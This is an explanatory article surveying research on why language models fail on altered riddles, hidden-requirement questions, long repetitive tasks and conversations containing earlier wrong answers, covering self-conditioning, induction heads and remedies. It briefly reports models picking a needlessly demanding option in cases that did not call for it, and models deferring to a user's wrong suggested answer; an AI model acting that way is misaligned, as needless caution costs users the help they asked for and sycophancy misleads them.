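### Riddles without the trick

Famous riddles give a model a very strong frame, and changing one word can make that frame no longer fit. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the name of his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, which leaves nothing to solve because Monday is three days after Friday.

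They made 30 such pairs and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% of them correctly and 50.5% of the real ones. The models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles.

Models get altered riddles wrong partly because they remember the originals. Fascendini and colleagues showed each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to write the rest. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. All the models had thinking switched off, so models that reason before answering may do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro still did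 well, reading most of the altered riddles literally.

Models also show this weakness on ordinary logic puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions that keep the form of the reasoning but change the answer. Leading models released between October 2024 and May 2025 solved nearly all the originals but did much worse than people on the altered versions, often giving the solution to the original puzzle. Asking for structured reasoning helped but didn't close the gap.

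### Newer models and attempted fixes

The original car wash question has become a weaker test because newer models may have seen the answer in their training data. A model can also get it right by favoring the cautious option. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 everyday choices in pairs that differed by only a few words. For example, changing a couch to a lamp makes it reasonable to carry the item by hand. A model that understands the hidden requirement should choose the more demanding option, such as driving, when the requirement applies and the easy option when it doesn't.

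| | Chose the demanding option when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never failed Wunderlich's test, but here it also chose the demanding option in almost a fifth of the cases where nothing called for it. Its record on the car wash question may owe something to that habit. (The human figures are a little flattering, because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which the raters agreed.)

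Models still struggled most with questions where some object had to be at the destination. Only 47% of GPT-5.4's answers to these questions were correct. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, models chose to drive 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues tested models as of July 2026, and newer ones have come out since, so it is unclear how well the best models of late 2026 do.

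In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) included two slightly newer models in their tests. They wrote 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%. These rates don't represent everyday performance, because Wu and colleagues kept the requests that a strong model had failed.

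In some answers, the model mentioned the problem and then helped anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of all cases. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked each model about the underlying fact without the original task. All four then got it right more than 90% of the time. The models had the relevant knowledge and didn't act on it, which counts against blaming these errors on never having handled a spoon or driven a car. The case of the AI shopkeeper will test that explanation.

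Since models have the knowledge, a better prompt might get them to use it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a short prompt asking for structured reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose to drive in 100 runs out of 100. Every answer also mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model had not just guessed right. But when the same instructions were part of longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, the model was right in 30% of runs with one prompt and in none with another.

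Wu and colleagues had more success. They substantially raised two models' scores by telling them to check first whether a task was possible. But every request in their test was impossible, so a model that simply became more suspicious would have improved too. On Li and colleagues' pairs, testing three similar instructions on four models produced only one reliable improvement in twelve combinations, a gain of 0.04 for DeepSeek R1. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions barely changed how often it met a real requirement, but made it choose the demanding option five percentage points more often when there was no need.

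## The running-sum experiment: earlier mistakes make later ones more likely

An agent's mistakes usually stay in its context from one turn to the next. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether those mistakes cause new ones. They gave language models a long task that repeats one simple step and needs no planning or outside knowledge. The models became less accurate as they went on, partly because the context grew longer and partly because it contained their own errors.

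### Keeping a total

The model first receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn it gets one word, adds that word's number to the total so far and replies with the new total, without writing out any working. The paper's sample dictionary includes alarm (88), coach (−31) and doubt (−64). Suppose these are the first three words and the model slips on the second:

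| Turn | Word | Correct total | Model's total | Did the model add correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 0 + 88 = 88 | 88 | Yes |
| 2 | coach | 88 − 31 = 57 | 67 | No |
| 3 | doubt | 57 − 64 = −7 | 67 − 64 = 3 | Yes |

The last total is wrong only because the model started from a wrong one. Sinha and colleagues therefore use two measures. *Task accuracy* is the share of runs with no mistakes so far, so this run counts as a failure from turn 2 on. *Turn accuracy* is the share of runs in which the latest update is correct, even if the starting total was wrong. Turn 3 therefore counts as a success, and the mistake in turn 2 isn't counted again on later turns.

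### If every step were equally reliable

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent and the model never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing *H* steps without an error is then *p*<sup>*H*</sup>. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate *s* and solving for *H* gives the longest task the model can complete at that rate:

> *H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

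For a success rate of 50%, rounding up, the formula gives:

| Accuracy per step | Steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,932 |

When accuracy is already high, a model that makes a tenth as many errors can do tasks about ten times as long. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% could therefore turn an assistant that can do an hour's work into one that can do a day's. The same improvement looks tiny in a test of single steps, which is the illusion in the paper's title.

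The computer scientist Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to reach a pessimistic conclusion in a 2023 talk, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (*autoregressive* models feed each token they write back into their input). *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) contrasts his argument with a model that can recover. If the model goes off track on 1% of steps and has a 20% chance of getting back at each step after that, it will be on track about 95% of the time, however long the task.

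In the running-sum task, a model can rarely recover from a mistake by luck, because the numbers vary so widely. Models still failed sooner than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with thinking switched off. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, and larger models lasted longer. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would have taken 69.

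Contrary to the assumption of constant accuracy, the models' accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, even though the turns didn't get harder. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they did either task alone, so neither explains the decline. Their accuracy still declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and only had to keep the total.

### Rewriting the history

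Models might get worse because the context grows or because it fills up with their mistakes, and in an ordinary run both happen together. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by replacing the model's earlier answers with answers in the same format that were wrong at a rate they chose. They then measured turn accuracy at turn 100.

Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy drops both as the context gets longer and as more of the earlier answers in it are wrong. They isolated the effect of length by keeping all the earlier answers correct and comparing accuracy at turn 1 and turn 100. They isolated the effect of errors, which they named self-conditioning, by keeping the history at the same length and increasing the share of wrong answers.

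Larger models lost less accuracy as the task got longer. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was fully correct. But their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. This self-conditioning effect did not shrink with model size, and if anything it grew.

The effect of length may have a separate cause. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes such errors to the small amounts of attention a model gives to irrelevant tokens. Each irrelevant token adds a little noise to the computation, and a longer context contains more of them.

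An error can also persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, number a series of records, which only required adding 1 each time. The model made no counting mistakes in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one number in the model's history to make it 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the changed number and was still exactly 10 too high up to twenty steps later. Turn accuracy would count those later steps as correct because each one correctly added 1, so one planted error in a very easy task did not lead to more counting mistakes.

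Reminding the model before each record of the last correct number brought it back to the right count within two steps, but the reminder requires software that already knows the count. Serval also made the model miscount in all 20 runs without planting any mistake, by putting a block of irrelevant text before each record.

### Continuing a pattern

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that makes few-shot prompting work. A history of wrong totals looks like a set of worked examples, and its most likely continuation is another wrong total. Larger models are generally better at picking up patterns in context, which would explain why they still show the effect. Treating one's own output as evidence, as in the two-box problem, would also make further mistakes more likely.

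Sinha and colleagues relate this to *exposure bias*, an older problem in which a model gets little practice in training at continuing text that contains its own mistakes. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) traces this concern to papers from 2015 and describes a more extreme effect in speech models, where an earlier guess about a speaker's emotion changes how the model perceives the current audio. If exposure bias is the cause, a model does badly after an error because the context is unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues give nearly the opposite explanation, that the model recognises a pattern of errors and continues it.

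Researchers have found parts of language models that continue patterns. A model's layers contain *attention heads*, components that each bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a kind they call an *induction head*. When a token A appears again, the induction head finds the token B that followed A last time and makes B more likely to come next:

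> [A] [B] … [A] → [B]

In the running-sum dictionary, "alarm" comes just before 88 (ignoring punctuation), so this rule could retrieve the number for "alarm". The rule requires two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so 88 carries the information "after alarm". The induction head then searches for a token with that information. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer isn't enough because B and the second A share no information at the start.

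The same rule could mislead a model later in the task. Once "alarm" has come up in the conversation, it has been followed by a running total as well as by 88, and an induction head might retrieve the total instead.

Olsson and colleagues showed by experiment that induction heads cause much of the pattern learning in small attention-only models. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational, such as the heads forming at the same point in training as the ability to learn from context.

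In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for heads that copy mistakes. They gave older models examples with wrong labels, such as vegetables labeled as sports. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate after 40 wrong examples than after 40 correct ones. When only half the examples were wrong, the gap was 12 points. Using the logit lens, they found that the wrong labels reduced accuracy mostly in the later layers. Removing those layers raised GPT-J's accuracy after wrong examples from 37% to 48%.

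They then disabled five heads that copied wrong labels, which narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples by 38.9% on average and hardly affected accuracy after correct examples. This seems to count against a single skill, because it removed some harmful copying and kept the useful kind. But *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) warns that disabling such heads may damage other abilities, because the heads also help with tasks such as ciphers and base-8 addition.

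Exact copying can't fully explain self-conditioning, because the next wrong total is usually a number that hasn't appeared before. The model would have to learn something more general from its history, such as that totals in this conversation don't follow from the words.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) studies *function vector heads*, which do something closer to this. They encode the task that a set of examples demonstrates, without copying any particular answer. Across 12 models, disabling these heads badly damaged few-shot learning. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, as long as the heads that did both jobs stayed active. Some function vector heads start out as induction heads early in training.

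Other recent work also limits how much induction heads can explain. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that none of the ten heads most responsible for repeating a user's suggested answer in Llama-3.1-8B met the criteria for an induction head. Induction heads do remain central to copying exact sequences. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models built with a separate copying component. In one test, the rest of the model developed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

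Whether a model copies an example or works out the rule behind it also depends on its training. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models made-up word endings: "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. An example showed that "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um", and the model had to fill in "big many wug". The rule gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six preferred the copied answer, eight preferred the correct one and three were in between. Size didn't determine which answer a model preferred, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rule. Disabling the heads that most favored copying didn't remove the preference for it, so that preference doesn't depend on just a few heads.

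Exact copying matters more when an agent repeats a command that has just failed. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, gave six models of at most 1.7 billion parameters a choice of four tool calls. The probability of choosing a particular faulty call rose from 0.06 to 0.54 once the history contained that call and its error message. The call's text alone accounted for 83% of the effect. Copying was weaker in the larger of these models, whereas self-conditioning did not weaken with size in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. Copying and self-conditioning may therefore have different causes, but the two sets of models don't overlap in size.

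### Models that think before each answer

When Sinha and colleagues switched on thinking in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Other studies have found that earlier errors still mislead some reasoning models, so this result doesn't hold for every model and task.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning may weaken the models' tendency to continue whatever is in the context. Researchers had already proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy for exposure bias in 2015. The second is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. The new reasoning didn't refer back to the model's earlier answers. A model can do this task without those answers, because the context still contains the dictionary and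 every word so far.

If the protection comes from reinforcement learning, it should carry over to an agent's work. But if it comes from a fresh start, agents are less protected, because they usually keep their reasoning from one tool call to the next.

Sinha and colleagues asked ordinary models from the Gemma 3 family to reason step by step, but the models stopped doing so when the history left out their earlier reasoning. The researchers therefore kept reasoning in the history, using a program to write versions with and without mistakes. The models still self-conditioned. This result fits both explanations, because the models had neither a fresh start nor the training that thinking models get.

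Thinking also let models do much more in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list the models could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get beyond six words. With thinking, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's score would require an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the scores only show how far apart the leading models were in 2025.

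### Checking answers and removing history

Sinha and colleagues also told the models to verify their last total on each turn, and recalculate it from the beginning if necessary, before adding the new number. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step did better at first, but the checking used so many tokens that they filled their context windows sooner and then did much worse. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Taking a majority vote over several answers from Gemma 3 12B helped only slightly.

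Removing old turns worked better. The fewer recent turns Gemma 3 12B could see, the longer it stayed accurate. The running sum is ideal for this remedy because the model needs only the dictionary, the new word and its last total. A coding agent, by contrast, may need to remember why it rejected a solution fifty turns ago.

Removing history can help in less artificial tasks too. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested six models that answered questions about videos over several messages. Deleting the models' earlier replies and keeping only the user's messages raised the accuracy of all six, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points.

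But deleting a mistake can make a model repeat it. When Gumaan deleted the failed call and let the model try again, exact repeats became 2.6 times as common, because the model was back in the context that had led to the failure. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help either. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong worked better, removing 76% of the effect.

In the running-sum task, correcting the history fixes the error, because the total exists nowhere else. But an agent's mistake may have changed a file or a database, which stays wrong when someone edits the history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They froze agents partway through a planning task, after the agents had stored a wrong value, then edited only the history and let another model take over. They measured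 how many of the next two or three items that model got right.

| Change to the history | Items correct | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A note that points out the error and gives the right value | 66% | 51% with a note that contains no useful information |
| The agent's action rewritten as if it had stored the right value | 44% | 50% with the error left in the history |

The rewritten history led to worse results than leaving the error visible, even though it resembles the fully correct history that gave the best results in the running-sum task. Truthfulness may not be the only reason, because the note also came as a user's message, while the rewritten action appeared to be the agent's own. In a second test, Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether a database update had really happened. When the update was missing, a success message instead of a failure message lowered the rate of completed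 tasks from 45% to 28%. When the update was there, the success message raised the rate from 38% to 49%.

### From sums to agents

To see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs that another group had published. The agents had done household tasks in a text-based game (ALFWorld), answered questions that call for a general assistant (GAIA) and shopped in a simulated online store (WebShop). In one of the WebShop failures, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Sinha and colleagues estimated how many of the failures resembled self-conditioning:

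| Benchmark | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48% |
| WebShop | 33% |
| GAIA | 20% |

These numbers are much weaker evidence than the running-sum results. Sinha and colleagues searched for failures in which the agent repeated or built on earlier mistakes, but they didn't rewrite any histories to see whether the mistakes were the cause. The shopping agent might have kept searching badly because its plan was poor from the start. In tasks like these, whether a step was a mistake is also often a matter of judgment.

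The running sum avoids that difficulty because every step has exactly one right answer. In most of an agent's work, however, several plans may be good, some steps are harder than others, and the agent can often undo a mistake. Sinha and colleagues therefore treat success at the task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also note that further training might change their results, since nothing in the design of language models makes self-conditioning inevitable.

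How much a model's earlier replies harm its later ones can also depend on its instructions. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models with either their own earlier replies or the correct ones in the conversation history. With simple prompts, their answers were about equally close to the correct replies in both cases. With one overloaded prompt, the models that saw their own replies went wrong within ten turns and never recovered. In one example, a model answered "Roger" three times in a row and failed to hand an aircraft over to the next control facility. It made the handover correctly when it saw the correct history.

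## Wrong answers left in a conversation

In the running-sum experiment, earlier mistakes stopped causing new ones when Sinha and colleagues let the models think before each answer. But adding numbers is an unusually simple task. Real conversations contain buggy code, failed solutions and guesses about what the user wants, which also make later answers worse, often even when the model thinks first.

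### A wrong answer from the user or the model

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in conversations with ten models across ten tasks. In some conversations, the user suggests the answer, for example by adding "I think the correct answer is 12". In others, the answer appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user repeats the question without pointing out the mistake. The researchers call the resulting harm *pigeonholing*, because the earlier answer confines the model to a narrow set of responses.

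Three of the models were large commercial ones: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 43 questions about geometric shapes, a wrong suggestion from the user lowered their accuracy by 39% on average, and wrong earlier replies lowered it by 37%. On coding problems, the drops were 45% and 36%.

The coding figures apply only to hard problems. For each model, Nam and colleagues picked 50 problems, from a set of 511, that the model had already failed once. The comparison is still fair, because each model faced the same 50 problems with and without the planted code. But the figures don't show how much worse the planted code would make a model do on problems it can usually solve, where a first attempt would rarely leave wrong code behind.

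Nam and colleagues argue that being good at a problem gives a model little protection against a planted wrong answer, citing weak correlations between its accuracy on each question before and after the planting. The correlations were weak for GPT-4.1, at 0.13 and 0.22, but ranged from 0.52 to 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those two models mostly kept doing best on the questions they had found easiest, so testing them on problems they had failed may make the effect look larger than usual.

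In multiple-choice tests of three small open models, one wrong earlier reply lowered accuracy by 10% to 42%, depending on the model. With five copies of that reply, the drop grew to between 24% and 62%. Two of the six tests limited the model's answer to 8 or 16 tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

The models also copied the planted answer rather than just making more random errors. On graduate-level science questions with four options, a model choosing at random among the three wrong options would pick the planted one a third of the time. With ten copies of the planted answer in the conversation, 75% to 99% of the small models' wrong answers matched it. Nam and colleagues had chosen that answer at random, so the models had no particular tendency to pick it beforehand.

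Models copy their earlier replies even when those replies have nothing wrong with them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro answered open-ended questions 50 times each, it gave about 49 different responses per question. After it saw five copies of one of its earlier responses, it gave about 8 different responses. This fits the explanation that self-conditioning comes from continuing a pattern, whether the pattern is good or bad.

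A reply can influence a model more when it seems to be the model's own. On controversial claims, the three commercial models departed from their usual yes or no in under 5% of answers. That rose to 18% when the user strongly supported the opposite view, and to 28% when that view appeared as the model's own earlier reply. Gemma 3 had shown a similar bias when it stood by its own visible answer but not by another model's.

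These results provide little evidence about thinking models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model for which Nam and colleagues listed a thinking limit, and they set it at 2,048 tokens.

### Wrong drafts and models that think

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that reason before they answer. Each model received a problem and a wrong draft solution from the same model or a different one. It was instructed to check the draft step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then give its own solution. Contextual drag is the drop in accuracy compared with solving the same problem without a draft.

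Four of the eight tasks were sets of competition math problems. The others were science questions, general-knowledge questions, code puzzles and a number game. On the math problems, most of the open models lost about 10 to 20 percentage points. The table shows results for 21 problems from HMMT 2025, a math competition. For the last column, the models were also told in the prompt that the draft's answer was wrong.

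| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | One wrong draft, labeled as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | Not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 77.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 42.9% |

Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that three strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. A second attempt is most useful on these problems, but a model's average loss over all problems would probably be smaller.

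The selection also makes the results for the strongest models hard to interpret. GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points on any of the four math sets and gained a point on one. Two Gemini models had similarly small losses. But the problems were easy for these models, and the drafts came from weaker models. The experiment doesn't show how much a leading model would lose from its own wrong draft of a problem that is hard for it.

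The instruction to check the draft caused more than half of GPT-OSS-20B's drop in score on the HMMT problems. When Cheng and colleagues removed it, the model's score rose from 20.5% to 42.3%. But removing it lowered Nemotron-32B's score on the science questions from 49.4% to 39.4%.

Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly try to improve its own work, using each answer as the draft for the next. This is closer to how an agent works, because some of the drafts were right. Accuracy still fell over successive rounds. When the researchers instead took a majority vote over independent attempts, accuracy rose as they added more attempts.

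### Knowing that the draft is wrong

Failing to notice the mistake does not fully explain why the models failed, because telling them about it did not always help. Cheng and colleagues repeatedly stated in the prompt that the draft's final answer was incorrect and told the model not to copy it. Nemotron-32B recovered most of what it had lost, but GPT-OSS-120B did even worse on all four math sets than it had without the warning.

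The general-knowledge questions were an exception. Five of the six models did better with a labeled wrong draft than with no draft. These questions were multiple choice, so the label may have helped by ruling out one option.

A model might respond better to a mistake it finds itself. To test this, Cheng and colleagues looked only at replies in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In these cases, Nemotron-32B scored 85.7% on the HMMT problems, compared with 80.4% without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B scored 33.9%, compared with 57.2% on the same problems without a draft.

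This selection should favor the models, since a model is more likely to catch a mistake in a problem it understands. GPT-OSS-20B's low score therefore shows that noticing the error isn't enough for every model. Similarly, when given impossible requests, some models mentioned the flaw and then helped anyway.

### Errors that keep their structure

A model can reject a draft's answer and still follow its approach. Cheng and colleagues measured this with the Game of 24, in which the player has to combine four numbers to make 24, using each number once. Suppose the numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8:

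> Wrong draft: (7 + 8 ÷ 8) × 4 = 32
> Solution A: (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4 = 24
> Solution B: 7 × 8 − 4 × 8 = 24

Each expression can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where the branches join. The *tree edit distance* is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into another, where each change adds, removes or relabels one number or operation. Solution A is one change from the draft, because only the plus sign differs, while Solution B is several changes away.

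After seeing a wrong draft, models gave answers that were closer to it, on average, than the answers they gave without a draft. This held even when the prompt said the draft was wrong. It also held when Cheng and colleagues removed a line that allowed the model to reuse good ideas from the draft, so that permission doesn't fully explain the effect.

The distance doesn't measure whether an answer is right, as Solution A shows, and a small repair to a nearly correct draft is a sensible way to solve the puzzle. But the models' accuracy also fell. Qwen3-32B solved 78.5% of the puzzles without a draft, 43.4% after one wrong draft and 25.5% after two. Together, these results suggest that the models often stayed near an approach that didn't work.

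### Instructions that arrive piece by piece

A wrong answer can also come from answering too soon. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split tasks that normally come as one complete instruction into several messages. In one example, the user asks how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then gives the other facts one at a time.

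If the model answers before the user mentions the melting, it may say three hours. That answer is reasonable given the information it had, but the correct answer is five. If the model keeps its first answer after the user mentions the melting, it has a stale belief.

Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and math, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Splitting the instruction lowered scores by an average of 39%. A conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly, so the models often had several chances and still did worse.

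The two thinking models did about as badly as the rest. OpenAI's o3 kept 64% of its original score on average, and DeepSeek-R1 kept 61%. Their replies were about a third longer than the other models' replies. Laban and Hayashi found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions. A model can later confuse these assumptions with what the user asked for.

The models could often still do the tasks, but not reliably. For each instruction, the researchers compared a model's best and worst results over ten conversations, using the 90th and 10th percentiles. The best results fell by only 16%, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points.

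Some extra tests help to separate the effect of missing information from the effect of the conversation itself:

| How the user gives the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces as a list in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One new piece per message, with all the earlier pieces repeated | 65.3 | 61.8 |
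| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

In the last row, as in the second, the final message contains everything the model needs. The main difference is the conversation before it, which lowered GPT-4o's score by about 14 points and GPT-4o-mini's by about 18.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation: the models are capable enough, but communication between the user and the model breaks down. The small fall in the best results supports the claim that the models are capable enough. But if missing details caused the misunderstanding, restating all of them should mostly clear it up, and much of the loss remained after the user did so.

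Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the users in these tests and revealed at most one piece of information per message. Laban and Hayashi think that real conversations are messier and would cause more trouble. But many real follow-up messages don't depend on earlier ones.

### Leaving out the model's own replies

If a model's earlier replies mislead it, removing them should help. Huang, Choshen and colleagues tested this on real conversations between people and chatbots in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026). They gave four models, including GPT-5.2, either the full conversation or a version without the chatbot's earlier replies, and GPT-5 judged which response was better.

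One-sentence summaries of the model's earlier replies worked best, and often led to better responses than the full replies did. Keeping only the most recent exchange was often enough. Removing the model's replies but keeping all the user's messages lowered quality slightly, while deleting the whole conversation lowered it much more.

So little history was enough partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense by themselves. Others gave feedback specific enough for the model to start again from the user's messages alone. But if a user writes "the second one is not working", the model needs its earlier list.

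Huang and colleagues also looked for *context pollution*, in which something from an earlier reply wrongly affects a later one. In one conversation, a user asked for code to plot data with one method (UMAP) and later with another (t-SNE). The model introduced a bug by carrying over a setting that was right only for the first method. It wrote correct code when the earlier reply was removed. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the conversations and found pollution in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies and in 39.3% of conversations.

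To check whether long contexts alone caused the problem, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The problem disappeared in all 96 cases they tested. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they tested only replies that Claude had already flagged, some of which might have come out clean on any second attempt. The unrelated text also contained no earlier code or false fact to carry over.

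Their more direct test used math problems that Laban and Hayashi had split into pieces. When they removed the model's earlier replies but kept the user's messages, accuracy partly recovered. The replies therefore caused some but not all of the loss.

### Why thinking helped with sums

Wrong earlier totals didn't hurt the Qwen3 models in the running-sum experiment, but one wrong draft lowered Qwen3-32B's score on the HMMT problems by about 13 points. Different models alone don't explain this contrast, because Sinha and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both tested Qwen3 models with thinking switched on.

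The tasks differ in how much the earlier answer can help. In the running sum, the model can apply the method without its earlier answers. In a competition problem, finding a method is the hard part, and the draft provides one. Even a wrong draft contains several steps, many of which may be correct, whereas a wrong total is only a number.

Hiding old reasoning doesn't remove this influence. Both groups removed the thinking that had produced the earlier answers, but the drafts still contained a written solution that showed the model the earlier approach to the problem. Cheng and colleagues also told the models to examine the draft.

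No experiment changed these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. The form of the error can't be the whole explanation, because the wrong answers Nam and colleagues planted in the shape questions were also bare numbers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still did worse. Its limited thinking may have contributed.

Training a model with rewards for correct answers is not enough to protect it reliably from earlier wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might protect thinking models, but when Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B with rewards for correct final answers, its accuracy after a wrong draft rose by only 2 to 5 points. Nam and colleagues gave three small models similar training. On logic and knowledge tests with three wrong earlier replies, one model gained about 7 points on average and the other two hardly changed.

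An agent's history is usually more like the drafts than the running totals, because it contains code, plans and explanations that the agent can build on, whether or not they are right.

### Remedies and their costs

Nam and colleagues targeted the problem more directly in training by adding wrong answers to the conversations used in reinforcement learning and rewarding the model for answering correctly despite them. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy by 43% when the wrong answer appeared as the model's own and by 60% when it came from the user. In an extreme case, a small Qwen2.5 model answered 72% of science questions correctly despite the user's wrong suggestion before reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this to 14%, while training with the added wrong answers raised it to 92%.

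The training improved Qwen3-4B's results a lot on tests of social reasoning, but the model's average on the logic and knowledge tests fell slightly. The training also didn't reliably help models correct their own mistakes. To recover from a planted mistake, a model only has to perform as well as it normally does, but a model that fails on its own may not know how to solve the problem.

A model may also learn to distrust every earlier answer. The planted answers in these tests were always wrong, so a model that simply avoided them would have done well. Cheng and colleagues checked for this with a different kind of training, fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. The examples taught it to reuse a correct draft and start again after finding an error.

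Training raised the model's accuracy after a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6% on one math set, still below its 51.9% without any draft. On the other three sets, the gain was only 2 to 7 points. When the draft was correct, the trained model lost 22 to 28 points, even though half of its training examples had shown it how to use one.

Filtering cleans up the context without changing the model. In the better of two methods that Cheng and colleagues tried, the model first plans a solution without seeing the draft. It then picks out the draft steps that fit the plan and look correct, and solves the problem seeing only those steps. Nemotron-32B's score on the HMMT problems rose from 65.5% to 92.0%, well above its score without a draft. In many other cases, filtering only brought a model's score back to roughly what it would have been without a draft, or fell short of that. Throwing the draft away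 is often just as effective and takes less computation, since filtering at least doubles the computation needed.

Huang and colleagues built a cheaper filter for chats. A small classifier estimates the probability *P* that the model will answer better if it sees its earlier replies. The software keeps them if

> *P* − λ*L* ≥ τ

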